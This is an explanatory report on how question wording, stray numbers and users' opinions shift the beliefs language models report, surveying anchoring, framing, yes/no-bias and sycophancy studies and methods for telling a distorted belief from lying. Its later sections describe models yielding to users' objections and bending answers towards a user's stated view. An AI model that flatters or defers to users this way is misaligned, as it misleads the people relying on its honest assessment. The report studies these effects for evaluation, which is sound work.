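Huang and colleagues built a set of 100 questions called SynAnchors and tested eleven models on it. Sixty of the questions follow the two steps of the wheel experiment. For example, the model first says whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then estimates the number with that exchange still in its context. The other 40 put an irrelevant statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114", before a question, such as how much a pelican weighs.

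For the two-step questions, the researchers sampled 100 answers after the high anchor and 100 after the low one. They counted a question as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4. For the slot-machine type, they compared answers with and without the irrelevant number and required both a significant difference and an average change of more than 20%.

| Model | Index on two-step questions | Two-step questions anchored | Irrelevant-number questions anchored |
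|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.618 | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.463 | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.394 | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.475 | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 0.321 | 33.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 0.278 | 31.7% | 15.0% |

The index was above the human range for two of the eleven models, within it for four and below it for five. Estimates moved least in the larger models and those that reason before answering. An irrelevant number affected these models much less than a number they had just compared with the answer.

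Two features of the scoring probably exaggerate the effect. Huang and colleagues took the absolute value of each index, so a shift away from the anchor counted as much as a shift towards it. The average change on the slot-machine questions also includes sampling noise, because a variable model's answers differ even when neither prompt contains a stray number. The significance tests limit this problem for the percentages in the table but not for the average index.

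The choice of questions matters too. Huang and colleagues looked for questions that the models could not already answer, so SynAnchors measures anchoring where a model has little relevant knowledge. That is no longer true of every model. When Jhang reused 36 of the questions in 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash failed a preliminary check for answers they already knew, and Jhang dropped the planned significance tests on anchoring for them.

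Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, attached hints to the questions they put to GPT models and found anchoring even in the stronger ones. Neither telling a model to ignore the hint nor asking it to reason step by step reliably removed the effect.

This seems to conflict with SynAnchors, where anchoring was weaker in stronger models and with reasoning. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found less anchoring in reasoning models, in simulated price negotiations. Part of the explanation is that Lou and Sun asked for reasoning in the prompt, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 learned to reason at length in training. Huang and colleagues tried their own prompts on two smaller models, with mixed results. Having the model state a standard for its answer before giving it cut the share of anchored questions from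 34.7% to 24.7% for Llama-3.1-8B but left Qwen2.5-7B at about 40%.

The kind of hint is the other part of the explanation. Lou and Sun's hints were facts and expert opinions, which a capable model has some reason to use, unlike a number from a slot machine.

### Random numbers and reliable sources

Jhang separated these two cases by attributing the same number to different sources. For each of 50 factual questions, the anchors were the true value multiplied by 1.5 and divided by 1.5. In one set of prompts, Jhang described the number as coming from an unrelated random-number generator, and in another as coming from a reliable reference source. Each prompt ran in a fresh context, and a prompt with no anchor served as a baseline. AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues, also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and tests them with several kinds of prompt.

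With the "random" label, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 barely moved, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had an average index of 0.039. Qwen3-8B, running without its reasoning mode, had an index of about 0.946, so its estimates followed the supposedly random numbers almost all the way. (Jhang also tested whether asking for several estimates reduces anchoring; it did for Qwen3-8B but not for gpt-oss-120b.)

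An index of 0.946 is far higher than anything in SynAnchors. Jhang's "random" numbers were less obviously irrelevant than a slot-machine result, because the model had to compare each one with the true answer and the number was always within a factor of 1.5 of it. A pelican can't weigh 114 kilograms, but a number 50% too high for an unfamiliar quantity looks possible. With anchors this close to the truth, a model that copied every one would get a very high index and still look fairly accurate, with errors never much above 50%.

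In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) used an anchor that could not be informative, the sum of two dice. They tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities over fixed options instead of text, on a shoplifting case with sentences from 3 to 9 months. Raising the sum reported at the start of the prompt from 3 to 9 raised Jev's average sentence from 6.25 to 6.55 months. In the human experiment they adapted, in which legal professionals rolled the dice themselves, the same change raised the average from 5.28 to 7.81 months. Dividing each increase by the six-point difference in dice sums gives an index of 0.05 for Jev and 0.42 for the professionals.

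A number rarely appears in a prompt by itself. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems (2026)* reports that seven of eight models gave lower ratings to other models' work when the prompt included a record of an earlier score. But the record also changed how the prompt described the task, so the number may have caused only part of the drop.

### Tracing the effect inside a model

Behavioural tests measure how far a number in the prompt shifts a model's answer, but they don't reveal the mechanism. Two groups have looked for it in small models whose internal activations can be inspected.

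Huang and colleagues used activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the model normally, ran it again with part of the input corrupted, and then repeated the corrupted run while restoring the original activations at one word and one layer. If restoring them brought back the original answer, those activations mattered. On ten questions that had already shown anchoring, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered in the early layers, but their effect faded before the middle of the network. They mattered no more than the words naming the question's subject.

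In the tracing, the model's own first answer, "higher" or "lower", had almost no influence on its estimate. This suggests that a model which has just said "lower than 2,500" doesn't pick its figure to stay consistent with that reply, though ten questions in one model can't rule that out.

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) looked for the pathways between model components that carry the effect. They converted 100 estimation questions to multiple choice, with nine options that included the correct answer and both anchors. Each prompt opened with a slot-machine result, which a control prompt showed as a string of X's instead of a number. The options stayed the same, so the model saw the anchor value among them in both cases.

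They ran this test on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each before and after post-training. In all four models, a low number lowered the average estimate and a high number raised it. Since the options spanned the distance between the anchors, adding the two shifts gives a rough anchoring index. With post-training, the index rose from 0.25 to 0.34 for Qwen and from 0.08 to 0.09 for Llama.

Post-training also made the effect less consistent. Both anchors moved Qwen's estimate in the expected direction on 93% of the questions before post-training and 66% afterwards. Llama's figure fell from 85% to 58%. This may be because post-training concentrates a model's probability on a single answer, so the estimate stays the same on many questions and changes sharply on a few.

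To find the pathways, Owusu and colleagues used the gap between the model's raw scores for the correct option and for the anchor option. The anchor narrows this gap. They ranked every pathway by how much the anchor changed it and how strongly that change affected the gap. Then they ran the control prompt, kept the activations on the top-ranked pathways, and replaced all the others with activations from the anchored prompt. If C is the set of pathways they kept, the share of the effect it accounts for is

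(gap with C kept − gap with nothing kept) / (gap in the full control run − gap with nothing kept)

Suppose, for example, that the gap is 3 in the control run and 1 when no pathways are kept. If keeping a small set of pathways gives a gap of 2.8, that set accounts for (2.8 − 1)/(3 − 1), or 90%, of the effect.

Averaged over sets of different sizes, the best method for ranking pathways scored between 0.92 and 0.97 out of 1, while ranking whole components scored between 0.36 and 0.71. About two-thirds of the top 5% of pathways were the same for high and low anchors, and a set found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other, so the two appear to work through much the same mechanism.

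The pathways did not carry over as well between versions of a model. For low anchors, the top 5% of pathways in the original Qwen accounted for 92% of the effect in that model, but the top 5% from the post-trained version accounted for only 29% of it. In Llama the effect was concentrated in earlier layers, which fits what Huang and colleagues found, while in Qwen it was spread over the middle and later layers. A correction fitted to one model may therefore fail on another, or on the same model after further training.

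These studies do not settle whether an anchor changes what a model believes or only which answer it selects at the last step, because the gap between two options would narrow in either case. That gap was also an imperfect measure of anchoring, with a correlation of only 0.18 with the shift in the average estimate for post-trained Llama and high anchors. Neither study traced how a model processes a number that the prompt presents as reliable evidence. If a model processed a trusted figure and a slot-machine result through different pathways, an evaluator might be able to tell inference from contamination by looking inside the model.

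### Does resisting an anchor show a firm belief?

Anchoring might show how firmly someone holds a belief. Someone who knows that a week has seven days will not change her answer after seeing the number 12, but her guess at the number of fjords in Norway might change a lot. Bose reports that models showed no anchoring on known facts and near-total anchoring on invented quantities.

For a number from a trusted source, there is a simple mathematical case for the test. Suppose a respondent's belief about a quantity follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A source then reports the number a, and the respondent takes the source's typical error to be τ. By Bayes' rule, the new best estimate is

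(1 − w)μ + wa, where w = σ²/(σ² + τ²)

If the source had reported a high number instead of a low one, the estimate would have been higher by w times the difference. The anchoring index for this ideal reasoner is therefore exactly w, and a large shift is sound reasoning when the reasoner is unsure of its own estimate. If the source's typical error is 10, the index is 0.9 for a respondent whose own uncertainty is 30, 0.5 if it is 10, and 0.04 if it is 2.

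The index depends on two unknowns, the respondent's uncertainty (σ) and the error it expects from the source. A respondent with an uncertainty of 2 who takes the source's typical error to be 2 also has an index of 0.5, so an evaluator can't tell from the index whether the respondent was unsure of the answer or very trusting of the source. An evaluator who uses the same source for every question can still rank the model's beliefs from firm to loose without knowing σ, provided that the model trusts the source equally on every subject and the answers are on comparable scales.

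A random number, by contrast, carries no information, which amounts to an infinite τ, so w is zero however unsure the respondent is. An ideal reasoner with no idea how many fjords Norway has would still ignore the slot machine's number. Any shift toward a random number is therefore a mistake, and it can indicate weak belief only if it is larger when the belief is weaker.

There is some evidence that an anchor's pull depends on how confident the model is. Owusu and colleagues describe an earlier study by Owusu and Feldman, *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (2026), which measured how far an anchor moved a model's probabilities over the possible answers. Confident models could resist an anchor even when they were wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. This is encouraging for measuring belief, since a test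 of belief should respond to how sure the model is and not to whether it is right.

But a small shift does not always indicate a firm belief. Jev hardly reacted to the dice, yet its confidence in the sentence never averaged above 17.6%, on a scale where an even spread over the options scores about zero. The format may partly explain the small shift, because an average over widely spread probabilities tends to stay near the middle of a scale from 3 to 9 months.

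In *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, a study of pricing decisions, GPT-4o had an anchoring index of 0.13 and GPT-4.5 had one of 0.06, while the other models gave exactly the same price under every condition. Those models may have put nearly all their probability on a single price. But chat models often repeat one answer even when their token probabilities are spread across several, and an anchor could shift those probabilities without changing the most likely answer. An evaluator who has access to token probabilities should check them before concluding that an anchor had no effect.

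Another possible cause is familiarity with the experiment. Psychology textbooks describe many anchoring experiments that use wheels and dice, and a model may have learned from them to disregard such numbers. Imperatrice and colleagues found that Jev solved a famous probability puzzle every time but failed a reworded version every time. They did not write a reworded version of their anchoring task.

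Anchor resistance is most useful for comparisons within one model. An evaluator could measure it on the claim in question and on two control sets, one of facts the model gives correctly in every context and one of invented quantities it cannot know. If anchors shift the model's answer on the claim about as much as its answers on the invented quantities, the model probably had no settled estimate, and it makes little sense to accuse it of hiding one. If they shift the answer as little as they shift answers on the known facts, the answer is stable, but the model could still be lying.

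Anchoring can also lead an evaluator to conclude wrongly that a model is lying. One test for lying compares the model's answers to two prompts, only one of which gives it a reason to mislead. The evaluator may inadvertently add numbers to that prompt, such as the value of a contract or the failure rate at which a product would be withdrawn. If the model then gives a different probability, the numbers may have caused the change rather than the incentive. Both prompts should contain the same figures in the same places, and the evaluator should vary those figures separately to measure their effect.

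## Does the wording of a question change the belief a model reports?

A model's answer can change even when the prompt contains no new number. The standard example in people is a choice that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. A disease threatens 600 lives. One programme will certainly save 200 of them, and the other is a gamble that saves the same number on average. People tend to choose the certain programme, but when it is described instead as one in which 400 people will certainly die, they tend to choose the gamble.

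An evaluator who gets different answers to two wordings of the same question might suspect that the model is lying, so she needs to know which changes in wording should not affect the answer. Suppose the engineer from the earlier example wants to know whether the model thinks its program has a security flaw.

| What changes | One version | Another version | What a stable respondent does |
|---|---|---|---|
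| Gain or loss wording | "Of 1,000 similar programs, 800 passed an audit. How likely is a flaw in this one?" | "Of 1,000 similar programs, 200 failed an audit. How likely is a flaw in this one?" | Gives the same probability |
| Polarity | "Is the program secure?" | "Is the program insecure?" | Says "yes" to one and "no" to the other |
| Order | "Is it secure or insecure?" | "Is it insecure or secure?" | Gives the same answer |
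| Answer format | "Reply only 'secure' or 'insecure'." | "What do you think of its security?" | Leans the same way, but may voice doubts in the free answer |
| Language | The question in English | The question in Polish | Gives the same answer in translation |

Some versions of a question are less equivalent than they look. When an engineer asks whether a program is insecure, a respondent can reasonably take the question as a hint that the engineer may have found a problem. An instruction to play a role can also change whose view the model is supposed to give.

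### Gains and losses

Binz and Schulz (2023) found a framing effect in GPT-3. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested later models on four scenarios like the disease problem, each worded both as a gain and as a loss. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option every time under gain wording and 38% of the time under loss wording. Across the six models, this gap ranged from 27 to 79 percentage points. All six models date from 2024 or 2025 and answered without reasoning first.

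The models could also read up to four cards with more details about the options. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the details counted against the gamble, so they may have pushed models towards the safe option without making them less sensitive to wording. Chandramouli and Gernand point out that their two disease scenarios may not be exact complements, since "200 people are saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated.

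Reasoning models may be less sensitive to wording. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models and 360 people on choices between gambles. Models trained for mathematical reasoning barely reacted to the order of the options or to whether they were worded as gains or losses. Conversational models reacted strongly to both, and they reacted considerably more than people did to gain or loss wording.

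Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, found no such advantage. Seven models answered management scenarios on scales of 7 or 11 options, and the reasoning models were no less biased overall than their non-reasoning counterparts. Framing shifted the answers by about a third of the scale, in the opposite direction from its effect on humans. Both studies used few questions, with three pairs of gambles in the first and five framing scenarios in the second. The results may conflict because the types of question differ. A model can calculate a gamble's average payoff and get the same result under either wording, but a management scenario may have nothing to calculate.

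A model's familiarity with the experiment can also matter. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave gpt-oss-120b the disease problem as a routine task and found a gap of only 2 points, with the model nearly always choosing the safe option. When the prompt named the experiment, the gap was 62 points. The gap was 79 points on an invented scenario, so the model was not just repeating the published result. It may have been acting out the result such an experiment is supposed to produce, though Bose used only one scenario of each kind.

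Most of these experiments measure choices, which are indirect evidence about beliefs. A model can believe that the gamble has a one-in-three chance of success in both versions and still prefer it only when the prompt mentions deaths. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) reports that models become more human-like on preference tasks as they become more advanced, while advanced, large models often answer rationally on belief tasks. But wording can still affect the probabilities a model reports. Jhang found that asking for a weight with each of several estimates widened the gap between two framings by 3.9 points.

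In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether wording changes the advice models give, which depends on both beliefs and preferences. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes, and told seven models either the chance of a good outcome or the chance of not getting it. The recommendation (yes, no or uncertain) differed between the two wordings in 32.4% of cases. It switched between yes and no in only 0.6% of cases, and all the other changes were to or from "uncertain". Stating the chance of not getting the good outcome also raised the models' risk ratings by 0.29 points on a five-point scale. When a model's answer changes to "uncertain", an evaluator may therefore mistake an effect of wording for evasion.

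### Yes, no and the order of the options

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, a bias called acquiescence. In 2024, Tjuatja and colleagues tested models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3 generation for this and four other human survey biases. Changes to the prompt affected the models' answers, but not in any consistent pattern. Small formatting changes could also undermine conclusions about a model's values. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that moral judgments changed when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)".

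Later studies found more systematic effects. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. It also tested everyday conflicts modelled on a Reddit forum, with some versions asking about taking an action and others about not taking it. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the four models leaned towards "no", and the gap between "yes" and "no" versions averaged between 9.8 and 33.7 points for them, compared with 4.6 points for people.

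The models also favoured inaction. In dilemmas about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. Many people think that acting and failing to act differ morally, so this difference is not purely an effect of wording, and it is easier to defend than answering "no" to both a question and its opposite.

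The direction of such a bias can depend on the comparison. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models to classify legal texts, first with a choice such as "valid" or "void", then with yes-or-no questions about whether they agreed, or whether they disagreed, that a clause was valid. In English, all five gave more answers equivalent to "void" once the question called for "yes" or "no". Four also said "no" to the disagree version more often than they had chosen "void" at first. Braun concludes that models lean towards "no", whatever that answer means.

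The original choice between "valid" and "void" is a poor baseline because it may have its own bias. A more direct test is to use Braun's counts to add each model's rate of "yes" to the agree version and its rate of "yes" to the disagree version. For a stable respondent, the total should be 100%. It is between 120% and 130% for four of the models, which indicates a lean towards "yes", and 98% for GPT-4o. The cause of the lean is unclear, because the prompt also listed "Yes" before "No" and this order may have contributed. Braun found no clear pattern in German and Polish, but each language had its own set of documents, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of language itself.

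Haonan Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the effect of the answer word from the effect of its position. Huang gave 20 moral dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in about 1.35 million calls. Some prompts asked whether the model approved of an action and others asked whether it opposed the action, with either "yes" or "no" printed first.

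Let d be the rate at which a model endorses the action when asked if it approves, minus the rate when asked if it opposes. (Saying "no" to the second question counts as endorsing the action.) A stable respondent has a d of 0, a model that always says "yes" has a d of 1, and one that always says "no" has a d of −1. If w is the pull towards the word "yes" and f is the pull towards whichever word comes first, then

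- with "yes" first, d = w + f
- with "no" first, d = w − f

Half the sum of the two results is therefore w, and half the difference is f. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, d was −0.91 with "yes" first and −0.49 with "no" first, so w was −0.70 and f was −0.21. This means the model had a strong bias towards "no" and a weaker one towards the last option.

Other models had a bias that this test could not detect. Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, and varied which letter meant which. GPT-5.6-Luna had looked almost unbiased on ordinary yes/no questions (d = −0.08), but with letters it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed (d = 0.42). It did the same with other pairs of labels. A bias against the word "yes" may have cancelled this tendency in the ordinary questions, or the unfamiliar labels may have created it. Reasoning changed the biases but did not reliably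 remove them, although Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its maximum setting.

### Separating wording from chance

Two answers can also differ by chance. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025), researchers asked GPT-4o 1,000 times, in the same words, whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, where diverting a trolley kills one person to save several. The model said yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7% of the time, and mostly avoided a clear answer in the rest. At those rates, anyone who asked twice would get one yes and one no about a quarter of the time.

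To separate the two sources of variation, an evaluator can write several versions of a question and ask each one several times in fresh contexts. Suppose two models each give twelve probabilities, in percent, that a program has a flaw:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10, 20, 20, 30 | 30, 40, 40, 50 | 50, 60, 60, 70 |
| Model B | 10, 30, 50, 70 | 20, 40, 40, 60 | 20, 30, 50, 60 |

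Both models gave the same twelve numbers, but for different reasons. For model A, the variance within each wording is about 67, which is the sampling variance. The averages for the three wordings are 20, 40 and 60, and their variance is 400. Chance alone would make averages of four answers differ a little, so the evaluator subtracts a quarter of the sampling variance:

wording variance = 400 − 67/4 ≈ 383

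Wording therefore accounts for 383/(383 + 67), or about 85%, of the variance in a single answer. For model B, all three averages are 40 and the sampling variance averages about 422. The same subtraction gives a negative number, so the evaluator treats it as zero and finds no sign that wording matters.

Repeating the same wording more often helps with model B but not much with model A. If the evaluator asks model A only one version of the question, its average answer will typically be about 20 points away from the average over all reasonable wordings, however often she asks. Asking twelve wordings once each would reduce the typical error to about 6 points, but she still needs to repeat some of them to separate the variance between wordings from the variance between repetitions. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all the wordings share, such as a pull towards "no", unless she includes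 reversed versions of the question.

Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison for three models. Pairs of answers disagreed 7.1% of the time when the wording was the same and 34.3% of the time when one wording described gains and the other losses. Chance therefore explains only a small part of the effect. But they ran the models at temperature 0, which suppresses most random variation, so the gap would probably be smaller at an ordinary temperature.

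Sampling temperature can change the result of this test. Suppose a model has a 55% probability of saying "yes" to one wording and 45% to another. At temperature 1, wording accounts for about 2% of the variance in its answers. At temperature 0, the model always says "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, so wording accounts for all of the variance. An evaluator should therefore run the comparison at temperature 1 or use token probabilities.

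Because results vary with wording, a thousand replies to one version of a prompt may measure the response to that version precisely but provide little evidence about a model's underlying bias. Pagliaro's 2026 study of a Bias Strength Index measured eleven biases in eight models and separated statistical noise from uncertainty due to the prompt's wording. As Bose summarizes it, wording was the larger source of uncertainty for most of the biases. Many of the effects were significant in an analysis of individual trials but failed a stricter test based on different versions of the prompt.

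### A distorted belief or no belief

If a model's answer depends heavily on wording, the model may have a belief that the wording distorts, and the evaluator can try to correct for this. But the model may also have had no belief about the question until the wording produced an answer. In that case, the average over many wordings is a number the model never believed, just as the merged distribution of an expert panel may be one that no expert holds.

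Huang's study offers good evidence that some models have stable views even when their answers vary. The models rated each course of action on numerical scales, in 24 versions that varied the scale, its direction and the wording. On a stance measure from −1 to 1, the typical spread between versions was about 0.14, even though biases in some yes/no answers were several times larger. Huang also had the models state decisions in their own words, and another model classified them. For the typical model, these decisions correlated at 0.87 with the ratings.

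Huang models a yes/no answer as a stance plus a push from the wording. If θ is the stance, m is the size of the push and s is how gradually the model moves from one answer to the other, the probability of endorsing the action is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

The sign before m depends on which way the wording pushes. Suppose m is 0.2 and s is 0.1. For a close question with a θ of 0.1, the probability is 95% under one wording and 27% under the other. For a clear question with a θ of 0.8, it is above 99% under both. A distorted belief should therefore produce large shifts on close questions and small ones on clear questions, and the evaluator should be able to predict their direction. A model that gives steady answers may also have faced no close questions.

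If the wording produces the answer, the shifts should be harder to predict. They might change size or direction from one paraphrase to the next, or be just as large on questions where the model had seemed sure. Chandramouli and Gernand found some signs of this. Paraphrases that kept the same gain or loss wording changed the framing gap by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap still differed by 35 to 48 points between versions after the model had read the cards. A distorted belief could also produce such differences if each paraphrase distorted it by a different amount, but an evaluator would then be unlikely to recover the belief.

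When Zhang and colleagues stated the chances of both success and failure in every prompt, disagreement between the gain and loss versions fell from 34.2% to 6.7%. This is a good way to get consistent advice, but the result fits both explanations. The change makes the two prompts nearly identical, and a model with no prior belief would also give similar answers to similar prompts. Telling models to work out both probabilities themselves reduced the disagreement only to 22.8%.

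People, too, often form judgments when asked. Huang cites decades of survey research showing that a recorded answer depends on both the respondent and the questionnaire. Someone asked about an unfamiliar tax may have no existing opinion and form one from whatever the question brings to mind. Still, newly formed judgments are not always arbitrary. Few people have ever considered whether 17 times 6 is more than 100, but those who can multiply will reach the same answer however the question is worded.

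The same distinction is useful for models. A model asked about a new program has to work out its answer on the spot, so an evaluator should not expect a stored one. She should focus instead on whether different wordings lead to the same answer when the model has no reason to mislead. If they do, she can repeat them all with an incentive to mislead and check whether most of the answers move in the direction the incentive favours. Otherwise, she has no settled belief to compare with the suspicious statement.

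## How far do other people's opinions move a model's answer?

Even a carefully worded question can include the asker's opinion. Suppose the engineer asks whether the program has a security flaw and adds that she has checked and is sure it doesn't. If the model now gives a lower probability of a flaw, it may have learned something from her, or it may just be agreeing with her.

A model learns from testimony when it gives someone's statement the weight it deserves as evidence. It shows sycophancy when it shifts its answer towards what the user appears to think or want, and conformity when it shifts its answer towards the stated answers of other respondents. A model that learns from testimony still reports what it believes, but a sycophantic or conforming model may not.

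### How much an opinion should count

Bayes' rule provides a yardstick. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.8, and a user who is right about such claims 60% of the time denies it. The user would deny a true claim 40% of the time and a false one 60% of the time, so the new probability should be

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.32/0.44 ≈ 0.73

Suppose a model gives its answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 0.8, and a user who is right 60% of the time on such questions says the answer is wrong. Her denial justifies lowering the probability to 0.73, so if the model lowers it to 0.5, the extra 0.23 is deference. Her denial should reverse the model's answer only if she is right more than 80% of the time, and repeating it without new reasons should change nothing further.

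The same rule applies to groups. If six people who are each right 60% of the time independently deny the claim, the probability should fall to 0.26. If five of them copied the first, it should stay at 0.73. A model that goes along with a majority is therefore making an error only if it gives the majority more weight than its members' knowledge and independence justify.

In ordinary conversation, nobody knows how reliable the user is. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) therefore treats Bayes' rule as a standard for judging a model's change of answer, not as a description of how models work. It also argues that the change should be judged by the evidence available at the time, because good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer.

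### Advice with a stated track record

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested how Google's Gemma 3 12B responds to advice when the prompt states the adviser's accuracy. Gemma chose between two latitudes for a city, then saw the answer of a fictitious adviser model and how often that model was supposedly right, from 50% to 100% of the time. Some prompts showed Gemma its own first answer, and others replaced it with "xx". The researchers took Gemma's confidence from its token probabilities, rescaled to match its accuracy.

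When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, while supporting advice moved it only 1.095 times as far as the rule prescribes. In the example above, a ratio of 2.58 would lower the model's confidence from 0.8 to about 0.61 instead of 0.73.

When an adviser with 50% accuracy disagreed with Gemma's first answer to a two-option question, Gemma usually switched unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77, even though such an adviser is no better than a coin flip. The threshold rose to 0.92 for advisers with 60% accuracy and 0.96 for those with 70%, when it should have been 0.6 and 0.7. Some of these switches were probably due to sampling noise, since Gemma also changed some answers when it got no advice.

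Gemma switched its answer after opposing advice 39.2% of the time when it could see its first answer, compared with 85.0% when that answer was hidden. GPT-4o was also more likely to keep an answer it could see, and it too gave opposing advice too much weight. An evaluator who asks a question twice can therefore get different results depending on whether the first reply is still in the conversation. The models probably didn't overweight opposing advice to flatter the user, because the advice came from another model.

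*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari et al., 2025) tried to isolate the effect of an opinion being the user's. Models estimated, for example, how a negotiation would end or whether an action was moral. The prompt included no opinion, a named third party's opinion, or the user's opinion. The study measured how far the estimates shifted in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, an opinion from someone who is right 60% of the time should move any estimate by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

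A user's opinion moved GPT-4o-mini by 0.40 on average, which would be justified if users were right about 60% of the time. Most of that shift (0.32) also appeared when the opinion came from a third party. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by only 0.15. The small Llama 3.2 1B moved by 1.16, which would be justified if users were right 76% of the time, but third parties' opinions hardly moved it. Its shift looks much more like sycophancy, unless users know more than the other people in the prompts.

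Atwell and colleagues also calculated what each model should have concluded from its own stated probabilities. This second standard gives the user's opinion no weight, so it counts even a justified response to that opinion as an error. It is also noisy, because the models typically missed it by about 0.3 before anyone offered an opinion.

### Giving way to the user

Many studies only count how often a model changes its answer when a user objects. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro mathematical and medical questions, then objected with increasing force, from a bare "I think you are wrong" to a made-up citation. They found sycophancy in 58.19% of cases, but the model moved from a wrong answer to a right one in 43.52% of all cases and from right to wrong in only 14.66%.

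*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses this test but counts only changes from right to wrong answers, because other changes are "not clearly an error". In *FIGS* (2026), a grading model looks for reversals after the user applies pressure without giving new reasons. This rule is closer to the Bayesian standard because it depends on what the user offered, not on whether the new answer was correct.

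Small details of the objection can matter more than the feature under study. Fanous and colleagues reported that models yielded more often when the objection came before their answer than when it came after. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that the milder early objections named an alternative answer, while the milder late ones did not. In their tests on small open models, naming an answer raised the share of replies that followed the user by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. Once both objections named one, the effect of timing reversed in three of five tests. Responding more to a named answer makes some sense if the model treats the objection as testimony, since "I think the answer is C" contains more information than "are you sure?"

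More recent models differ widely in how far a user's opinion moves their answers. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) used prompts about 349 claims, such as that social media makes teenagers anxious, in which the user sounded anywhere from sceptical to convinced. Other models judged how strongly each prompt and each reply supported the claim. The score is the slope of the reply's log-odds against the user's log-odds, times 100. At a score of 28, a user who goes from sounding 50% sure to sounding 90% sure would move a reply from 50% to about 65%.

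| Flagship model, August 2026 | Score in conversation | Score when given a task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +1 | +19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +5 | +17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +7 | +18 |
| Grok 4.6 | +14 | +34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +16 | +65 |
| GLM-5.2 | +28 | +70 |

Botas and colleagues chose claims about which users were unlikely to know anything the model didn't, and removed prompts that contained new evidence, so a model should score close to zero. The ranking of the models is more reliable than their scores, which vary with the prompt writer. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash.

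A low sycophancy score can also come from a model that ignores everyone's opinions. Shapira and colleagues gave four models multiple-choice questions along with a suggested answer that contradicted the model's own. When the suggestion came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, the figures were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 was rejecting right answers as well as wrong ones. Any training against sycophancy, including the truth serums discussed later, needs a check for this side effect. A model may even overcorrect and move away from the user's view, which most sycophancy scales can't record, according to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026).

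A model's average score is also a poor guide to how far opinions will move its answer to a particular question. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical conversations over several turns, found that an especially vulnerable question had about 16 times the average odds of a sycophantic answer, compared with 5.6 times for an especially vulnerable model. Evaluators should therefore measure the effect of opinions on the question they care about.

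### Turning an assertion into a question

Removing the opinion from the prompt may work better than telling the model to resist it. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten assertions, ranging from a plain statement to "I am convinced that…", and gave all the versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two grading models scored the replies for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

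Replies to questions scored close to zero, and replies to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher. Scores rose with the user's certainty and were higher for statements worded as "I believe" than for those worded as "the user believes".

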